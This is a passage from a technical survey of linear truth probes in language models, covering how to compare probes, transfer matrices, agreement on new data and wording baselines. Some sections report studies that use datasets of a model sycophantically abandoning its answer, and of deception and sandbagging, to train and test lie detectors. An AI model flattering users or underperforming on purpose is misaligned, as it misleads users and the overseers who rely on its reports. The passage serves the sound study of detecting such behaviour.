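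A high correlation within a class shows that the probes share something besides the label, but it may not be a finer measure of truth. Two probes that both respond to probable text would give high logits to the same true statements. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because probes trained on few examples have noisy weights. To estimate this noise, a researcher can train two probes by the same method on separate halves of one dataset and compute their correlation within each class on new statements. If the two probes being compared correlate as strongly as these do, they differ no more than they would from a change of training examples.

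### Predicting performance on another dataset

The best-known evidence for the Mahalanobis cosine concerns AUROC. Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B with several kinds of dataset, including definitions, fiction, ethical judgements and sycophantic answers (in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user). They tested each probe on the other datasets. Each time, they also computed the Mahalanobis cosine between that probe and one trained on the test dataset, using the test dataset to calculate Σ.

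A linear fit on this cosine predicted the first probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine. The squared Spearman correlations, which measure only rank order, were 0.95 and 0.75. Plain cosines were near zero for most pairs, so they hardly differed between the definitions probe, which had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, and the sycophancy probe, which had 0.60 on definitions. The follow-up split each test dataset in two, using one half to train the second probe and estimate Σ and the other half to measure AUROC. On the same model and layer, R² was again 0.98, while plain cosine's fell to 0.44.

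Ying and colleagues also ran five simulations with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, a few of which carried most of the variation. In each, they fitted one probe to labelled data by linear discriminant analysis, constructed others at various angles to it and tested them all on the same data. The data ranged from normally distributed to skewed with many extreme values. R² was between 0.957 and 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for plain cosine.

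The follow-up explains the straight line. Let s be a probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data, its gap divided by the typical standard deviation of its logits within a class. If half the statements are true and the logits are normally distributed within each class, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the second probe separates the classes very well, r is close to s/√(4 + s²).

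| s | AUROC | r | 0.5 + 0.564r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

AUROC and r both level off as s grows, with such similar curves that plotting AUROC against r gives nearly a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.564, whatever the dataset.

### How much of the fit is built in?

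One of the two probes was always trained on the test domain, and such a probe nearly reproduces the labels there. Agreeing with it is therefore almost the same as being right, so the R² of 0.98 does not show that probes which agree with each other also generalise.

In the limit where the second probe separates the classes perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the first probe's logits and the labels. In this calculation, the labels are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the logits are in units of their standard deviation within a class. If half the statements are true, the covariance of the logits with the labels is s/2 and the variance of the logits is 1 + s²/4. The correlation is therefore (s/2)/√(1 + s²/4) = s/√(4 + s²), the same expression as in the table. When the second probe's separation is less than perfect, the exact formula divides this correlation by the second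 probe's correlation with the labels.

In the follow-up's data, that divisor is almost exactly 1. The largest signal-to-noise ratio any linear probe could achieve was at least 22 on every dataset and at least 88 in the main experiment. A ratio of 22 gives a correlation with the labels of 0.996. These ratios were computed on the same half of the data that trained the second probe, and they must be partly due to overfitting wherever that probe's AUROC on new statements is below 1. A linear probe with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labels when it is trained on about 2,000 statements or fewer.

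So in this experiment, the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC both mostly measure how well the first probe separates true from false. Other results in the follow-up fit this reading. Replacing the second probe with the difference between class means, which reproduces the labels less exactly, lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. Using only the covariance within the classes lowered it to 0.83. In theory, the correlation within the classes is s divided by the largest possible ratio. For a first probe with s = 3 and a largest ratio of 88, it would be 0.03, while the overall r would be 0.83. Overfitting probably makes the within-class correlation lower than it would be on new statements, but on these data the two probes' logits had little in common besides the labels.

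Still, the weighted cosine recovered how the first probe behaved on the test data, while plain cosine on the same pairs of probes did not. This required the covariances between activations. When Ying and colleagues kept the variances but set every covariance to zero, R² fell to 0.44 in the main experiment and to 0.002 on a set of general language tasks. The straight line may also fit other datasets less well. In simulations, R² dropped to 0.67 when the classes overlapped heavily and to 0.84 when the proportion of true statements varied widely.

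For two candidate probes that were both trained elsewhere, AUROC leaves their agreement wide open. If each has a correlation of a with the labels, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 2a² − 1 to 1. Under the assumptions behind the table, this gives:

| AUROC of both probes | Lowest possible r | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | −0.60 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.38 | 1 |

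Two probes that both score 0.76 on a new topic might rank its statements identically or in mostly opposite orders. We can't tell which from how closely each one matches a probe trained on that topic, because that match depends on the same s. To find out, we have to correlate the two probes' logits on the new statements.

This direct comparison needs no labels, whereas predicting AUROC from the Mahalanobis cosine needs labelled statements from the new domain to train the second probe. Someone with those labels could measure AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this need and suggest training the second probe with CCS, which doesn't use labels. The prediction would then depend on CCS finding truth in the new domain, and on someone choosing the right sign for the probe.

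In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) study how the agreement between linear classifiers changes when the data change, a problem closer to comparing two candidates. According to Ying and colleagues, the theory's similarity measure is algebraically the same Mahalanobis cosine.

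## Do probes found in different ways agree on familiar data, and does that predict agreement elsewhere?

To find a truth probe, CCS favours weights that give a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, while PCA takes the direction of greatest variation without this condition. If the condition matters, the two methods should often give different answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the answers matched.

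Their experiments use IMDb film reviews (positive or negative), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (texts to sort by topic). The activations come from Chinchilla-70B and two smaller Google models, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions). For the comparison with PCA, they averaged over ten CCS probes with different random starting weights. In every case they compared, CCS and PCA had positive error consistency, meaning they agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

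Averaging over the ten CCS probes does not distort the chance level, because that level is linear in the CCS probe's accuracy. But the average can hide a split. If PCA agreed with five CCS probes on 98% of the examples and with the other five on 60%, the average would be 79%, even though none of the ten pairs agreed at that rate.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. They cite Scott Emmons, who pointed out in 2023 that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, and suggested that much of the performance comes from the contrast pairs. On Chinchilla, PCA also matched or beat CCS at most layers, and its results varied less between random seeds.

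Both of these comparisons concern scores, so the direct measurement of agreement is better evidence that the two methods behave alike.

### What else could produce the agreement?

The two methods are more similar than their motivations suggest. CCS's final verdict is "true" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both probabilities come from the same weights w and the same bias, and the sigmoid always increases, so the condition becomes

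w · (x⁺ − x⁻) > 0,

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations of the two halves of the pair. The bias has cancelled out. PCA's verdict has the same form, with the top principal component u in place of w. Both methods therefore classify the same difference vectors by which side of a boundary through zero they fall on, and only the direction can differ.

By definition, the difference vectors vary most along PCA's direction, u. If the variance along u is 100 times the variance along any direction at right angles to it, and CCS's direction, w, has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with u, the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.95. If the scores are also normally distributed, the methods agree on about 90% of examples. So CCS needs only a modest overlap with the most prominent direction to reproduce most of PCA's classifications. This supports the view that the consistency condition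 adds little, but it also means that CCS and PCA don't provide independent evidence of the same feature.

Differences in difficulty between examples can also raise agreement above the chance level. Suppose half the examples are easy and half are hard, and each of two probes gets 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Each probe is 79% accurate overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 67%. But they agree on 96% of the easy examples and 52% of the hard ones, which averages to 74%. Their error consistency is 0.22, although they share only a tendency to fail on hard examples.

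Even when two probes make the same errors for a deeper reason, the errors alone don't show what that reason is. If the language model has a false belief, two good truth probes will both reflect it and be marked wrong. Two probes that detect the same irrelevant feature will also make the same errors. In the experiment that added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, two probes that separated the words perfectly would agree on every review once their signs matched. Each would be about 50% accurate on sentiment, so their expected agreement would be 50% if their errors were independent, and their error consistency would be 1.

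CCS and PCA may also agree with each other but not with other methods. On DBpedia with T5-11B, Farquhar and colleagues found that all the unsupervised methods performed around chance, although logistic regression could solve the task. A probe that is always right agrees with any other probe exactly as often as the other is right, so logistic regression and PCA must have disagreed on nearly half of the texts, at least among those used to train the logistic regression.

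### Similar scores at home, different behaviour elsewhere

Many studies of probes publish only each probe's score. These scores still set a minimum for how often two probes disagree. If two probes' accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, the probes must disagree on at least 30% of the statements.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 uncertainty probes, which predict whether a language model's own answer is reliable. These are not truth probes, but they use the same kinds of internal information. The table shows results for three designs tested on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA uses activations from a middle layer, and Uhead uses attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is chance.

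| Design | Trained on the test dataset's own training data | Trained on several other datasets, including the same task | Trained on several datasets from a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.27 |

Across each row, the test data stay the same and the training data change, so each score belongs to a different trained probe. The first column alone gives no reason to prefer one design to another. Two probes that score 0.35 and −0.27 on average over the same test sets must rank the answers differently, but the three probes that score 0.63 may or may not rank them the same way.

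An older experiment shows how much equally accurate classifiers can differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which revisits these models, reports that all 100 started from the same pretrained BERT and that their training differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the random batches of examples.

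All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that ignore grammar. Some of its examples swap subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

HANS has only two verdicts, "follows" and "does not follow", and the worst model was always wrong. It must therefore have agreed with the best model only where the best model was also wrong, on 33.8% of the examples. MNLI has three possible verdicts, and the accuracies of any two models there are compatible with agreement anywhere from about 67% to nearly 100%. So some of these models disagreed heavily on HANS, but we can't tell from their accuracies whether higher agreement on MNLI would have predicted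 higher agreement on HANS.

The general problem is called underspecification, which means that the training data and method don't determine which of several equally good solutions training will find. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it as a problem for machine learning as a whole in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Farquhar and colleagues use the same term for CCS, because any yes/no feature has a probe with the lowest possible loss.

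McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's training has many local minima (sets of weights that no small change can improve) that are about equally easy to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* cites later work by Juneja and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that work, the models that used grammar and those that mostly matched words lay in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

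How well this carries over to truth probes depends on the method. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has one best solution for a given set of activations, so changing the random seed makes no difference once training has finished. CCS has no such guarantee, and some CCS probes learned a character's opinion while others, trained from different starting weights, did not. Logistic regression probes can still differ if they use different training statements, layers or penalty strengths.

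### Agreement-on-the-line

Disagreement on new data can nevertheless be quite regular. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks trained to classify images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take many networks trained for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data, which needs labels.
2. For each pair of networks, measure the agreement rate on familiar data and on new data, which needs no labels.
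3. Convert each rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28, and makes the relationship straighter.
4. Plot the pairs, with familiar agreement on one axis and new agreement on the other, and fit a line.
5. If the points lie close to the line, use the line's slope and intercept to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

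Step 5 relies on a pattern observed in experiments. When networks' accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with their accuracy on new data, the same holds for agreement between networks, and the accuracy and agreement lines nearly coincide. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of pictures collected to reproduce the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. A network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore score Φ(0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205), or about 81%, on CIFAR-10.1. The accuracy line, which is fitted using labels, also gives about 81%.

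The same lines can be read as predictions of agreement. The last column gives the expected agreement on new data for a pair that agrees on 90% of the familiar data:

| New data | Slope | Intercept | R² | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 76% |
| ImageNetV2 (new everyday photos) | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 | 83% |
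| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 | 86% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 | no reliable prediction |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 | no reliable prediction |

On the first four datasets, agreement on familiar data predicts agreement on new data very well, but the slope and intercept differ for each dataset. To find them, a researcher has to measure agreement on the new data for many pairs of probes, and could then measure the pair of interest directly with little extra work. The method is useful for estimating accuracy without labels, but not for inferring agreement on an unseen topic from agreement on a familiar one.

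Truth probes are also a different kind of classifier from neural networks. When Baek and colleagues tried linear classifiers such as logistic regression on images, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line, and they concluded that the match was specific to neural networks.

### Linear heads on frozen features

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) revisits this question in a setting much closer to truth probes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI kept the weights of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, fixed and trained linear classifiers ("heads") on its internal features. They compared three sets of heads. In the first, the heads differed only in their random starting weights. In the second, they differed only in the order of the training examples. In the third, each head was trained on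 its own random 10% of the training data.

In all three sets, agreement on familiar images was strongly correlated with agreement on new ones. But the agreement line matched the accuracy line only for heads with different starting weights. In the other two sets, the agreement line lay much closer to the diagonal, because the heads agreed almost as often on the new images as on the familiar ones even though they were less accurate on the new ones. Using agreement to estimate accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 gave an average relative error of about 15% for different starting weights, 37% for different orders and 36% for different subsets.

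The researchers offer no theory of why starting weights matter so much. A likely reason is that training changes a linear head only slowly along directions in which the training features barely vary. If two heads start with different weights, much of their difference along those directions therefore remains after training. This remaining difference has little effect on familiar images, but it can change the predictions on images whose features vary more in those directions.

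If truth probes behave like the heads trained on different subsets, two probes trained on separate samples of the same dataset will tend to keep agreeing off the training distribution, whether or not they are right. For example, two probes might each be 95% accurate on city statements and agree on 95% of them, then drop to 70% accuracy on a new topic while still agreeing on 95%. Their error consistency would rise from 0.47 to 0.88 because they would now share most of their errors. Steady agreement therefore wouldn't show that the probes still worked.

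The method can fail even for heads with different starting weights. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the R² of the agreement line was 0.85 and the accuracy estimates were off by 66% on average. On the corruptions with an R² above 0.95, the average error was 5%.

Theory also gives reason for caution. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed regression models that learn weights for a set of random features. When there are more features than training examples and no penalty on the weights, disagreement on new data is an exact linear function of disagreement on familiar data if the two models have different random features, but not if they share the features and differ only in their training examples.

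Two truth probes that use the same activations but were trained on different statements most resemble this last case, though only loosely. The theory measures disagreement by squared differences between outputs, and its line connects models with different numbers of features, while a language model's layer has a fixed number of activations. The CLIP heads trained on different subsets did fall near a line, but they also differed in how long they were trained.

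Lee and colleagues also found that agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. On Camelyon17 and a set of small, corrupted ImageNet pictures, disagreement followed a clear line but prediction error did not. Disagreement doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't reflect a change in how the labels relate to the inputs. Truth probes could similarly keep agreeing in a regular pattern on statements where their shared direction no longer tracks truth.

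### What familiar agreement justifies

High agreement on familiar data justifies swapping one probe for the other on more data of the same kind. If two probes agree on all of 1,000 independent statements, their disagreement rate on statements drawn the same way is probably below about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% interval.

No such limit applies when the mix of statements changes. Suppose 2% of the familiar statements contain "not". Two probes could disagree on all of those and still agree on 98% of the familiar data. On a new dataset made up entirely of similar negated statements, they would never agree. Measuring agreement separately for each kind of statement would reveal this, but only for kinds that the familiar data contain.

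Low agreement on familiar data is more decisive than high agreement, because it shows that the two probes are not equivalent on any range of inputs that includes that data. The disagreement may still come from different thresholds or noisy weights rather than different features.

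## What does a transfer matrix reveal about agreement on new topics?

To find out whether truth probes work on new topics, researchers usually train one probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on every dataset. The resulting table of scores is called a transfer matrix. Two probes' scores on the same test set limit how often the probes can agree, sometimes to a narrow range.

### How to read the matrix

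Here is an invented example with accuracies. Each row is one probe and each column is one test set:

| Trained on | Cities | Translations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Translations | 85% | 97% | 20% |
| Arithmetic | 92% | 91% | 80% |

A researcher builds the matrix by splitting each dataset into a training part and a test part, fitting one probe to each training part with the same method and layer, and running all three probes on all three test parts. Signs and thresholds stay fixed. The diagonal cells show each probe's performance on new statements of the kind it was trained on, and the other cells show its performance off distribution.

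We can compare probes within a column, because its cells show different probes tested on the same statements. A row covers only one probe, so it contains no information about agreement. The diagonal cell, which shows the probe trained on that column's topic, gives a rough ceiling for the column. Even the probe trained on arithmetic gets only 80% of the arithmetic statements right, so the city probe's 55% looks less bad than it would next to a perfect score.

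The matrix is not symmetric. The arithmetic probe gets 92% of the city statements right, but the city probe gets only 55% of the arithmetic statements right. This can happen when one dataset contains a shortcut. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both datasets. A second activation is 3 for true and −3 for false statements about cities, but is 3 or −3 at random in arithmetic. Mass-mean probing gives weights of (2, 6) on cities and (2, 0) on arithmetic. The arithmetic probe is right about every city statement, while the city probe mostly follows the second activation and is right about only half of the arithmetic statements. The plain cosine of the two weight vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference. The correlation of their logits can, since it is 1 on cities and 0.11 on arithmetic.

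A cell far below chance, like the translation probe's 20% on arithmetic, shows that the probe separates true statements from false ones there, but with the wrong sign. Averaging hides this, because the mean of 20% and 80% is 50%, which is also the expected mean for two probes that guess.

### What two accuracies imply

Suppose two probes have accuracies a and b on the same test set, and both are right on a fraction q of the statements. Only the first is right on a − q, only the second on b − q, and both are wrong on the remaining 1 − a − b + q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

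agreement = 1 − a − b + 2q.

The fraction q can't be larger than the smaller accuracy, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. Neither q nor the fraction on which both probes are wrong can be negative, so q is at least the larger of 0 and a + b − 1. Agreement is therefore at least |a + b − 1|.

| First accuracy | Second accuracy | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 94% | 100% |
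| 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The rate at which two probes agree can vary only slightly when their accuracies are near 0% or 100%, but widely when both are near 50%. Accuracies off the training distribution are often in the middle, so a transfer matrix often leaves agreement on new topics uncertain.

A transfer matrix can still sometimes prove that agreement falls, even if nobody has compared the probes' individual predictions. In the invented example, the translation and arithmetic probes are 85% and 92% accurate on cities, so they agree on at least 77% of the city statements. On arithmetic they are 20% and 80% accurate, so they agree on at most 40% of the statements.

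Separate accuracies for true and false statements narrow the limits on agreement further. Suppose two probes are both 70% accurate on a balanced test set, but the first correctly classifies all the true statements and 40% of the false ones, while the second correctly classifies 40% of the true statements and all the false ones. The probes must then agree on exactly 40% of the statements in each class, and therefore 40% overall.

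### Why AUROC cells don't give these limits

Many published matrices contain AUROC instead of accuracy, and AUROC values put no limits on the agreement rate. Two probes with an AUROC of 1 both rank every true statement above every false one, but they never agree if one has a bias that makes it label everything true and the other labels everything false. Two probes with AUROCs of 1 and 0 agree completely if both label everything true.

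New topics make this a practical problem because they can shift all of a probe's logits at once. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) approximates a statement's activations by taking the average for its topic, then adding a truth direction if the statement is true or subtracting it if the statement is false. Negated statements get a further term. In this approximation, moving to a new topic adds the same constant to a probe's logits for true and false statements, and the constant differs between probes.

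Suppose two probes both give logits of 3 to true city statements and −3 to false ones. On a new topic where half the statements are true, the first probe's logits all rise by 4 and the second's stay the same. The first now gives 7 to true statements and 1 to false ones, so it classifies them all as true. Both probes still have an AUROC of 1, but they agree on only half of the statements.

Subtracting the new topic's average activation from each statement's activation removes the shift. This needs no labels, but it works properly only if about half the statements are true. Agreement is worth measuring with and without this correction, because a disagreement that disappears after it comes from the thresholds.

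AUROC does limit agreement about rankings, because it is a probe's accuracy at ordering true–false pairs. The derivation above therefore also applies to pairs. If two probes have AUROCs of A and B and there are no ties, the share of true–false pairs that both put in the same order is between |A + B − 1| and 1 − |A − B|. These bounds don't apply to verdicts, or to how the probes rank two true statements, but we can calculate them from published AUROC matrices.

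### An agreement matrix for each test set

The obvious remedy is to compare the verdicts directly. For each test set, we can make a second table with the agreement rate of every pair of probes. Suppose three probes are all 70% accurate on a new topic:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| B | 98% | 100% | 42% |
| C | 42% | 42% | 100% |

The three probes would have identical scores in the transfer matrix. The agreement matrix shows that A and B make nearly the same predictions, while C disagrees with both almost as often as is possible at its accuracy.

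An agreement matrix is symmetric and doesn't need labels. Ten probes and ten test sets give 100 transfer scores and 450 agreement rates (45 pairs on each test set), but all of them come from the same saved logits, so adding the agreement rates takes little extra compute. The same layout works for error consistency or logit correlation.

Agreement matrices are most useful where the probes fail. If two probes each have 50% accuracy, a transfer matrix shows the same values whether they agree on 95% of the statements, perhaps because they follow the same irrelevant feature, or on only 50%, perhaps because their errors are independent.

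### New topics

An early large comparison, from 2024, combined eight ways of finding a probe, 18 training datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat to produce roughly 1,500 probes, and tested each on all 18 datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy achieved by training directly on the test dataset. The best probe recovered about 93%.

These results are encouraging for transfer, but two probes could still disagree often. If direct training gives 90% accuracy, a probe that recovers 80% of this is 72% accurate, and two such probes could agree on as few as 44% of the statements. The measure also doesn't subtract chance, so where direct training reaches only 60% accuracy, a coin toss recovers 83% of it.

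Bürger and colleagues used a stricter design with six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical element symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. They estimated a general truth direction from five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each topic had been held out once. In LLaMA3-8B, the AUROC on the held-out topic was close to 1 every time. Two probes that both reached 0.98 would put at least 96% of the true–false pairs in the same order.

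So for short factual statements, a change of topic alone need not lower a probe's accuracy much. But training on five topics makes it harder for a probe to rely on a shortcut that works for only one, so a probe trained only on cities may do worse. Bürger and colleagues also report that logistic regression did about as well as their own method on unseen topics, but their method did better on unseen types of statement.

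### Other kinds of truth, and lying

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth as well as the topic. Five of their datasets cover definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*) and ethical truths. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on these and on several kinds of lying.

For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and maths questions to find out its own answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched from its own answer to the expert's, this counted as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. Another dataset was the expectation-inverted one described earlier, in which true statements count as lies.

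Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and the probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another's domains. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, so it must order at least 94% of the true–false pairs in that domain the same way as the empirical probe.

The same probes did poorly on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the other direction, the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of only about 0.28, so on each of the five kinds of truth it orders at most a third of the true–false pairs the same way as the probe trained on that kind.

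Some of this inversion comes from the labels. A probe that tracked only literal truth would learn from the expectation-inverted data to classify true statements as lies, and it would score 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe uses literal truth mixed with something else. A very low score in the matrix can therefore mean that two probes use the same feature with opposite signs.

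The results also depend on the model's training, so a transfer matrix for one version of a model may not hold for another. Ying and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test on the base version of Llama-70B, before it was trained to be a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

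### Harder tasks

A probe can also fail when the topic stays the same but the task gets harder. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B both easy and hard statements about cities. The easy ones place a city in a country, while the hard ones make a claim about a list, such as that exactly two of five named cities are in Germany. They also tested equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

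A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the first probe did not capture information that was available. The two probes order between 39% and 75% of the true–false pairs the same way, so they differ on at least a quarter. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check a list of two by looking up both facts directly, while longer lists require it to count. In their tests, performance began to fall at lists of three, even for probes trained on lists of that length.

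The arithmetic results show why the diagonal matters. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59 on new equations of the same kind. Low scores in this column are not evidence that different tasks have different truth directions, because no linear probe did well there. The model may not have worked out the answers, and Poulis and colleagues did not check this against its output.

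They also caution that harder statements are longer, so length could explain part of the drop. Their matrix changes with the prompt, too. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model read the statements without instructions. When the prompt asked the model to judge each statement, the probe's AUROC on these facts was 0.96. A claim that two probes agree on a topic should therefore specify the statements, the prompt and the layer.

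### A matrix with near-chance transfer

A 2026 test on deception shows much worse transfer. It used five open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters and three datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). Each model has a three-by-three matrix of AUROC scores for probes trained to separate honest from deceptive responses. The average was between 0.88 and 0.91 on the diagonal, but only 0.468 over the 30 off-diagonal cells.

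The cells differ a lot, although their average is close to what guessing would give. The probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging across the five models, while the other 25 cells average about 0.52. The sandbagging probes scored at least 0.99 on sandbagging, so a model's role-playing and sandbagging probes can put no more than about 28% of the honest–deceptive pairs there in the same order.

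These numbers may reflect differences between the datasets more than deception. The role-playing data consist of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so a probe could have learned features of the format. Also, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote all of the responses, and the smaller models only read them. The smaller models' activations may not represent another model's lies the way they would represent lies the smaller models told themselves.

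### How much could the wording explain?

A high score on a new dataset may come from the wording of the statements instead of the model's knowledge. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests this with classifiers that never see the model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each statement only by the short sequences of letters and words that it contains.
2. Train simple classifiers to predict the labels of the source dataset from these descriptions, and choose the best one on held-out source statements.
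3. Apply this classifier to the target dataset without any changes.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a truth probe trained on the same source dataset.

Garg applied this to the results that Marks and Tegmark had published for LLaMA-2. The table shows accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
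| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish translations, so the probes must have used something else. Garg expresses this as the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves, which is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94, if perfect accuracy is the maximum. The two probes also agree on at least 94% of the translations, even though they read different models.

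The second row is more surprising. The wording classifier is 99% accurate within larger_than, because statements that begin with a large number are usually true. In smaller_than this pattern is reversed, so the classifier gets every statement wrong. The 13B probe is nearly as wrong, as we'd expect if it had learned which number is larger instead of whether the statement is true. The 70B probe is close to chance. Given these accuracies, the two probes must agree on 38% to 52% of the statements, although they were trained with the same method on the same statements.

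When the wording classifier falls far below chance, Garg compares the accuracies directly instead of calculating the share of improvement. Garg also notes that a better classifier might get more out of the wording, so these baselines are lower bounds on what wording alone can achieve. The baselines also leave out anything that requires knowledge of the world. For example, a probe that detects probable text could transfer to Spanish translations, where truth and probability are closely related, but a wording classifier trained only on number comparisons could not.

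The same idea applies to agreement. If two probes agree on a new topic, we can also measure how often each agrees with the wording classifier. If all three usually make the same prediction, the wording is enough to explain the probes' agreement.

This would be a useful check on the five kinds of truth. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced biases. It made the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so "not" could signal falsehood in several of the datasets. But the effect may be small. If a quarter of the false statements contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a probe that detected only this word would have an AUROC of 0.625, far below the scores Ying and colleagues found.

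### One general truth direction or many narrow ones?

Some researchers take failed transfer as evidence that a model has a separate notion of truth for each task. In *The geometries of truth are orthogonal across tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between tasks and that their directions were nearly at right angles. Those probes predict whether the model's own answers are correct, which is a somewhat different problem from judging whether statements it reads are true.

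The angles between the probes are weak evidence that they differ, because probes at right angles can still make the same predictions. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the cosine similarity of two probes and their transfer AUROC. The poor transfer is stronger evidence, because a probe that scores far below the task's own probe can't be equivalent to it.

Ying and colleagues reply that failed transfer shows only that training did not find a general direction. In the earlier example with two activations, the city probe failed on arithmetic because it relied on the shortcut, even though the first activation worked for both datasets. Logistic regression trained on both datasets would learn to rely on the first activation. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain,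 including on both kinds of lying.

A probe could also succeed across topics without the model having a general truth feature. Suppose one activation tracks truth only in city statements and is zero in arithmetic, while another does the reverse. A probe that adds them works on both datasets. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be such combinations.

Their steering experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. They pushed the activations of Llama-8B along different truth directions and measured how much more probability the model assigned to correct answers than to wrong ones. On average, the narrow directions increased this difference slightly and the general direction decreased it slightly. But the questions were all factual, which favoured the narrow directions for factual truth.

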